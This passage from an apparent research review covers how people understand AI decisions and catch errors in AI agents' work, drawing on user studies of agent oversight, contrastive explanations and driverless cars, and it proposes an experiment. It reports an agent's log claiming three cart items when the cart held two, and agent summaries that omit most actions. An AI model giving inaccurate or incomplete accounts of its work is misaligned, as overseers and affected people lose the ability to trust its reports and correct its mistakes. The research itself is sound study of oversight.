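Several participants sensed that something important was missing from their understanding but couldn't say what. An invitation to "contact us with any questions" wouldn't help them much. Others wanted someone else's judgement, and one asked the researcher, "Would you have said yes to this system?" Some had given up on understanding the system because they weren't interested or thought their opinion wouldn't matter. One job-seeker in this group believed the software served the employment agency's interests, not their own. A clearer description of the software probably wouldn't change that belief, but a real chance to get a decision corrected might.

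The interviews had only 24 participants, so they can't show how common these reactions are. They were also about a vote on a whole system, and people who have just lost a benefit may ask different questions.

### Who takes part in the tests

Researchers who develop explanation methods often don't test them with people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in their title or abstract. Suh and colleagues examined those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the full set, included a test of a method with people.

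The true share is probably much higher, because Suh and colleagues examined only papers that contained one of their search phrases, and those phrases did not include "user study", a common name for such a test. The search would apparently have missed the work of Sovrano and Vitali, Schmude and colleagues, and Cau and Spano, since none of their titles or abstracts contains any of the phrases.

Suh and colleagues point out that even if the true share were ten times their figure, only 7% of the papers would have tested a method with people. They also cite a review by Nauta and colleagues, which found that about one in five of 300 papers from leading AI conferences included an evaluation with users. Most papers therefore don't test explanations with people, but the share that do may be higher than 1%.

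Many of the tests Suh and colleagues did find were weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part, and several had only two or three experts. Many researchers recruited students to judge explanations meant for pilots or doctors. Many also asked participants little more than whether they found a method explainable, or compared the method with an obviously worse alternative, such as one with grammatical errors.

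None of the experiments described here followed people through a real decision about themselves. The job-seekers whom Schmude and colleagues interviewed came closest, but the software had never assessed them. Such studies are hard to run. A benefits agency can't ethically wrongly refuse people money to see whether they notice, and researchers who study real refusals may not know which ones are wrong until somebody has reviewed them. The people concerned can also be hard to reach. Schmude and colleagues contacted many institutions that care for older people, but none would take part, so they approached retired people at an apartment complex instead.

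There is even less evidence on differences in literacy, language and disability. None of these researchers set out to compare people on any of the three. Woodruff and colleagues recruited people with varied education and digital skills but put them in mixed discussion groups, which are a poor way to find out who struggles with a written explanation. Sovrano and Vitali designed their tool for people who can read English. Cau and Spano compared people who enjoy demanding mental work with people who don't and found no significant difference in accuracy or mental effort, but that result tells us little about people who can't read the explanation at all.

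Such differences could decide whether an explanation works. A blind applicant may get nothing from a bar chart without a text description. Someone still learning the language may not notice the difference between "you missed two payments" and "our records show two missed payments", although the second suggests that the records could be wrong.

Many people would show a letter like this to a relative or an adviser, so a test that makes participants read it alone could underestimate how useful it is, especially for those who read poorly. Kyle Behm's father, for example, recognised what his son's test result might mean. For people who rely on such help, researchers should test whether they and their helper can find the mistake together.

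## What tests of explained agent behaviour show

The best evidence on how well people find mistakes in an AI agent's work comes from users of agents, many of whom work at technology companies.

### Finding errors in an agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and runs code for its user. The agent lists its plan, describes each action, summarises groups of actions and stores screenshots of the websites it visits. The researchers ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who knew something about agents.

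In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. Another participant, who was ordering food, read in the log that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, although the cart on the website held only two.

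Most participants found the text and screenshots too long or repetitive, and several looked mainly at the final answer. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, with a list of the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's steps seemed reasonable, and the flowchart showed little else.

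The third study compared the original display with a new one that combined the checklist and the full trace. Each of 12 new participants judged four answers with each display, and half the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
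| Wrong answers that participants accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average time taken to catch an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

The new display didn't help participants catch more errors. Its small advantage in accuracy came from correct answers, two of which participants had rejected with the original display. Participants who caught an error did so faster, but those who missed one were more confident that the agent was right.

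These figures are imprecise because there were so few participants. The increase in confidence among people who accepted a wrong answer was 0.85 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 1.88. Participants could use the web to do the tasks themselves, which may also have hidden a difference between the displays.

The checklist may have caused some of the false confidence. It showed a green tick for each requirement marked as met in the agent's trace, even if the trace was wrong. If the hotel's agent had noted that Omar hadn't paid, a display like this could have put a green tick beside the mistake that lost him his room.

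### Stepping in while the agent works

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 48 people supervising an agent on live websites. It compared four arrangements that differed in how the person and the agent divided the work and how closely the person was involved. The arrangement affected how often people encountered problematic actions more reliably than it affected whether they could correct them. Plan-based arrangements had fewer problematic actions, but people's ability to stop the remaining ones didn't improve to the same degree.

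Chen and colleagues found signs that having the means to intervene was not enough unless people also recognised that a risky moment needed their judgement. A hotel manager who watches an agent send a routine cancellation command may see nothing unusual. She would have a better chance of protecting Omar if she read the plan beforehand and noticed that it ignores bank transfers.

Supervisors also don't read everything an agent displays. Several of the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) skipped the agent's reasoning or gave up on it because it took too long or contained too much information.

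### Asking why the agent did one thing instead of another

Omar may want to know why the agent cancelled his booking instead of sending him a reminder. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) presents a way to answer such questions for agents that reason from explicit beliefs (what the agent takes to be true), desires (the results it aims for) and intentions (the goals it is currently pursuing).

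The designer arranges the agent's goals and actions in a tree. In Winikoff's example, an agent can get coffee in three ways. The kitchen has free but poor coffee. To get it, the agent needs a staff card, either its own or a colleague's. Another colleague, Ann, has better coffee in her office, but the agent can get it only if she is there. A shop sells good but expensive coffee. The agent takes its own card and gets coffee from the kitchen.

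To explain why the agent took its own card, the program collects the goals above that action in the tree, the conditions that allowed it or ruled out other options, and the agent's preferences among the options that remained. This gives six reasons:

- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- A staff card was available.
- Its own card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
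- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If someone asks why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's, the program finds the point in the tree where those two options separate. It leaves out reasons that apply equally to both, such as Ann's absence. The two remaining reasons are that the agent's own card was available and that the agent preferred to use it.

If the person doesn't name an alternative, the program combines the answers for every one the agent could have chosen:

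E(X) = ⋃ E(X, F), for all possible alternatives F

E(X, F) is the set of reasons for doing X instead of F. The program leaves out a reason only if it is irrelevant to every alternative. In a simulation with 1,000 random trees, full explanations grew longer as the choices became more complicated, but the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length once the full one had more than ten reasons.

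Winikoff then tested the explanations on people recruited through Prolific and analysed the answers of 104. They read six short stories about a robot making pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone. Some received full explanations, some contrastive ones and some none. The participants had not given the machines a task and had nothing to lose if something went wrong.

Neither contrastive nor full explanations led to significantly more trust than no explanation. On a five-point scale, median trust in the robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.33 with none. Median trust in the drone was 3.67 with contrastive explanations and 3.5 with none. Full explanations led to significantly less trust than contrastive ones. In two of the six stories, people who read a full explanation were also less confident that the machine had acted correctly than people who read none.

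Winikoff suggests that long or complicated explanations may reduce trust. The stories may also have made the explanations unnecessary. For example, participants had already read that the robot had no mixer when they read the explanation that it mixed the ingredients by hand because it had no mixer. Omar, by contrast, doesn't know what the hotel's agent checked, so he has more to learn from an explanation. The machines behaved sensibly in all the stories, so the experiment couldn't test whether explanations help people notice bad behaviour.

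Participants preferred the contrastive explanation in two stories and the full one in two others, and had no significant preference in the remaining two. A contrastive explanation can fail if it assumes the wrong alternative. In one story, a drone with a low battery flew towards a charging station. The contrastive explanation was that the drone hadn't reached the station yet, which explained why it was flying there instead of charging but left out the low battery. Participants preferred the full explanation, which included it. Winikoff recommends letting people name the alternative themselves.

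### Explaining driverless cars to passengers and pedestrians

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2022) describes a passenger whose car has been stopped behind a truck for a long time. The passenger may wonder whether the car is waiting for the truck to move, waiting for a chance to pass it, or having a technical problem.

The method applies to systems that choose actions by estimating their value:

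value of an action = Σ P(s′) × [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

P(s′) is the probability that the action leads to situation s′, R(s′) is the immediate reward or penalty, and V(s′) is the value of what can follow. The factor γ gives less weight to later results. The software represents this calculation as a diagram of causes and effects, and searches for inputs that, if different, would have changed the chosen action. It can then put those inputs into a sentence.

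Suppose that waiting behind the truck carries a penalty of 10 points, while overtaking carries a 2% chance of a collision, which has a penalty of 1,000 points. The expected penalty for overtaking is 20 points, so the car waits. If there were less oncoming traffic and the risk fell to 0.5%, the expected penalty for overtaking would be only 5 points and the car would pass. The traffic is one cause of the delay. But the car would also have passed if its designers had set the penalty for waiting at 30 points, so their choice is another cause. The passenger probably wants to hear about the traffic, while residents whose street these cars keep blocking may care more about the designers' choice.

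In a user study by Nashed and colleagues, people significantly preferred these explanations to those from existing rule-of-thumb methods. That preference doesn't establish that they understood the system better or could tell when it had made a mistake.

Research by Omeiza and colleagues, which Winikoff summarises, is more relevant to someone injured by an automated car. Participants who received contrastive explanations of automated driving did not understand it significantly better than those who received ordinary "why" explanations, but they were significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss.

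If an explanation worked for passengers in a self-driving car, that would be weak evidence that it works for pedestrians. A passenger has agreed to the ride and may have several minutes to read a screen. A pedestrian who is about to cross needs to know within a second or two whether the car will stop, and has no time for reasons. After a collision, the pedestrian needs a much fuller explanation than a passenger stuck behind a truck, but may not even know which company runs the car.

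### What nuclear stakeholders and builders of agents want

Interviews can show what people want explained, but they don't test whether an explanation works. Luckcuck and colleagues describe an earlier study in which they gave scenarios to 16 people with a stake in the nuclear industry, asked what information they would want, and compared the answers with how people explain things to each other. Such interviews can help designers decide what a robot should record, but people inside the industry may ask for different information than people who live near a nuclear site.

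In *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 employees of a large technology company who had built and used systems in which several agents work together. The participants could therefore describe the needs of both developers and users. One wanted developers to see what each agent knows at every moment. For users, participants suggested summaries and a clear account of what the system can't do. Those who worked with strict compliance rules wanted to be able to trace how agents use data.

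One participant thought it was too early to offer users much transparency. Another described the problem the paper's title refers to, which is that transparency is crucial for long-term trust, but companies may not ask for it until someone has convinced them the system works. A third said developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong. If so, the first people a system harms are the least likely to get a good explanation.

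Naik and colleagues group the answers into the needs of developers, users and governance, which covers regulation and accountability. Omar doesn't belong to any of these groups, though one participant wanted transparency to cover a system's effects on other people.

### How far results from users apply to everyone else

None of these studies tested a language-model agent's explanations on people the agent had affected without their involvement. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), which examines agents working with less supervision, also notes that the material it analyses contains no data from users or affected people.

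Some of the results probably apply to affected people anyway. If technology workers find an agent's trace too long to check, Omar is unlikely to find it easier to check. The results on plans apply to him only indirectly, because he never sees the plan but benefits if the manager uses it to prevent a mistake.

It is less clear whether affected people would be misled by a plausible list of steps. The participants who accepted wrong answers mostly had no facts of their own to compare with the agent's account. Omar knows he paid, so he has a reason to doubt even a convincing account. But he cannot open the trace or repeat the task, as a user can, to check other points, such as whether the agent had permission to cancel bookings.

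Affected people also usually have less experience with agents. For certain failures in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), participants who considered the failure plausible but had never experienced it rated it as less noticeable than participants who had experienced it. Experience may teach people what to look for, but the difference could also arise because people can report only the failures they noticed.

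The participants' jobs limit the results further. Everyone in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues and by Naik and colleagues worked for a large technology company. So did most of the 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Those developers gave agents relatively small tasks, whose results are easier to review afterwards.

### A feasible test with affected people

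Researchers could run the missing test online with small sums of money. Participants would copy the details from ten photographed receipts, send five through a web form and five by email, and earn a £2 bonus if at least eight were correct. Other participants would act as users and tell an AI agent to check the work and pay everyone who qualified.

Half the people copying receipts would get clear photographs, but for this group the researchers would not connect the agent to the email inbox, so it would find only five receipts from each person and wrongly refuse the bonus. The other half would get photographs too blurry for most people to copy correctly, and the agent would have access to everything, so nearly all its refusals would be right. Unlike people who imagine a refusal, these participants would have relevant knowledge of their own about what they had sent.

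Each person refused a bonus would receive one of three messages. The first would give only the result. The second would add the agent's own summary, which may omit most of its actions, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found with programming agents. The third would give the result and an account checked against the execution trace, including how many receipts the agent found and where it looked. All three would contain the same link for contesting the refusal, and contesting it would take about five minutes.

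The researchers would subtract the share of right refusals that people contested from the share of wrong ones. They would also check whether people had worked out that the agent missed their emails. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference between two messages on the first measure, they would need about 200 wrongly refused and 200 rightly refused people for each message:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4 × 0.25 / 0.2² = 196

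The first bracket sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% and the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%. 4 × 0.25 is the largest possible combined variance of the four contest rates, and 0.2 is the difference to detect. Three messages would require about 1,200 people and £2,400 in bonuses, on top of the participants' ordinary pay.

The users would read the same messages and mark the refusals they thought were wrong. If the same message helped users and affected people most, developers would have some reason to rely on tests with users. Otherwise, they would need to test explanations on affected people separately.

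Everyone would receive the bonus in the end, and the researchers would warn participants at the start that software would check their work and might make mistakes. The warning would make the test less realistic, because Omar received none. Losing £2 is also much less serious than losing a hotel room, although people who came to earn money might readily contest it. A company could follow up with real customers by varying the explanations it sends, as long as a person reviews every case so that nobody loses money because of the wording.
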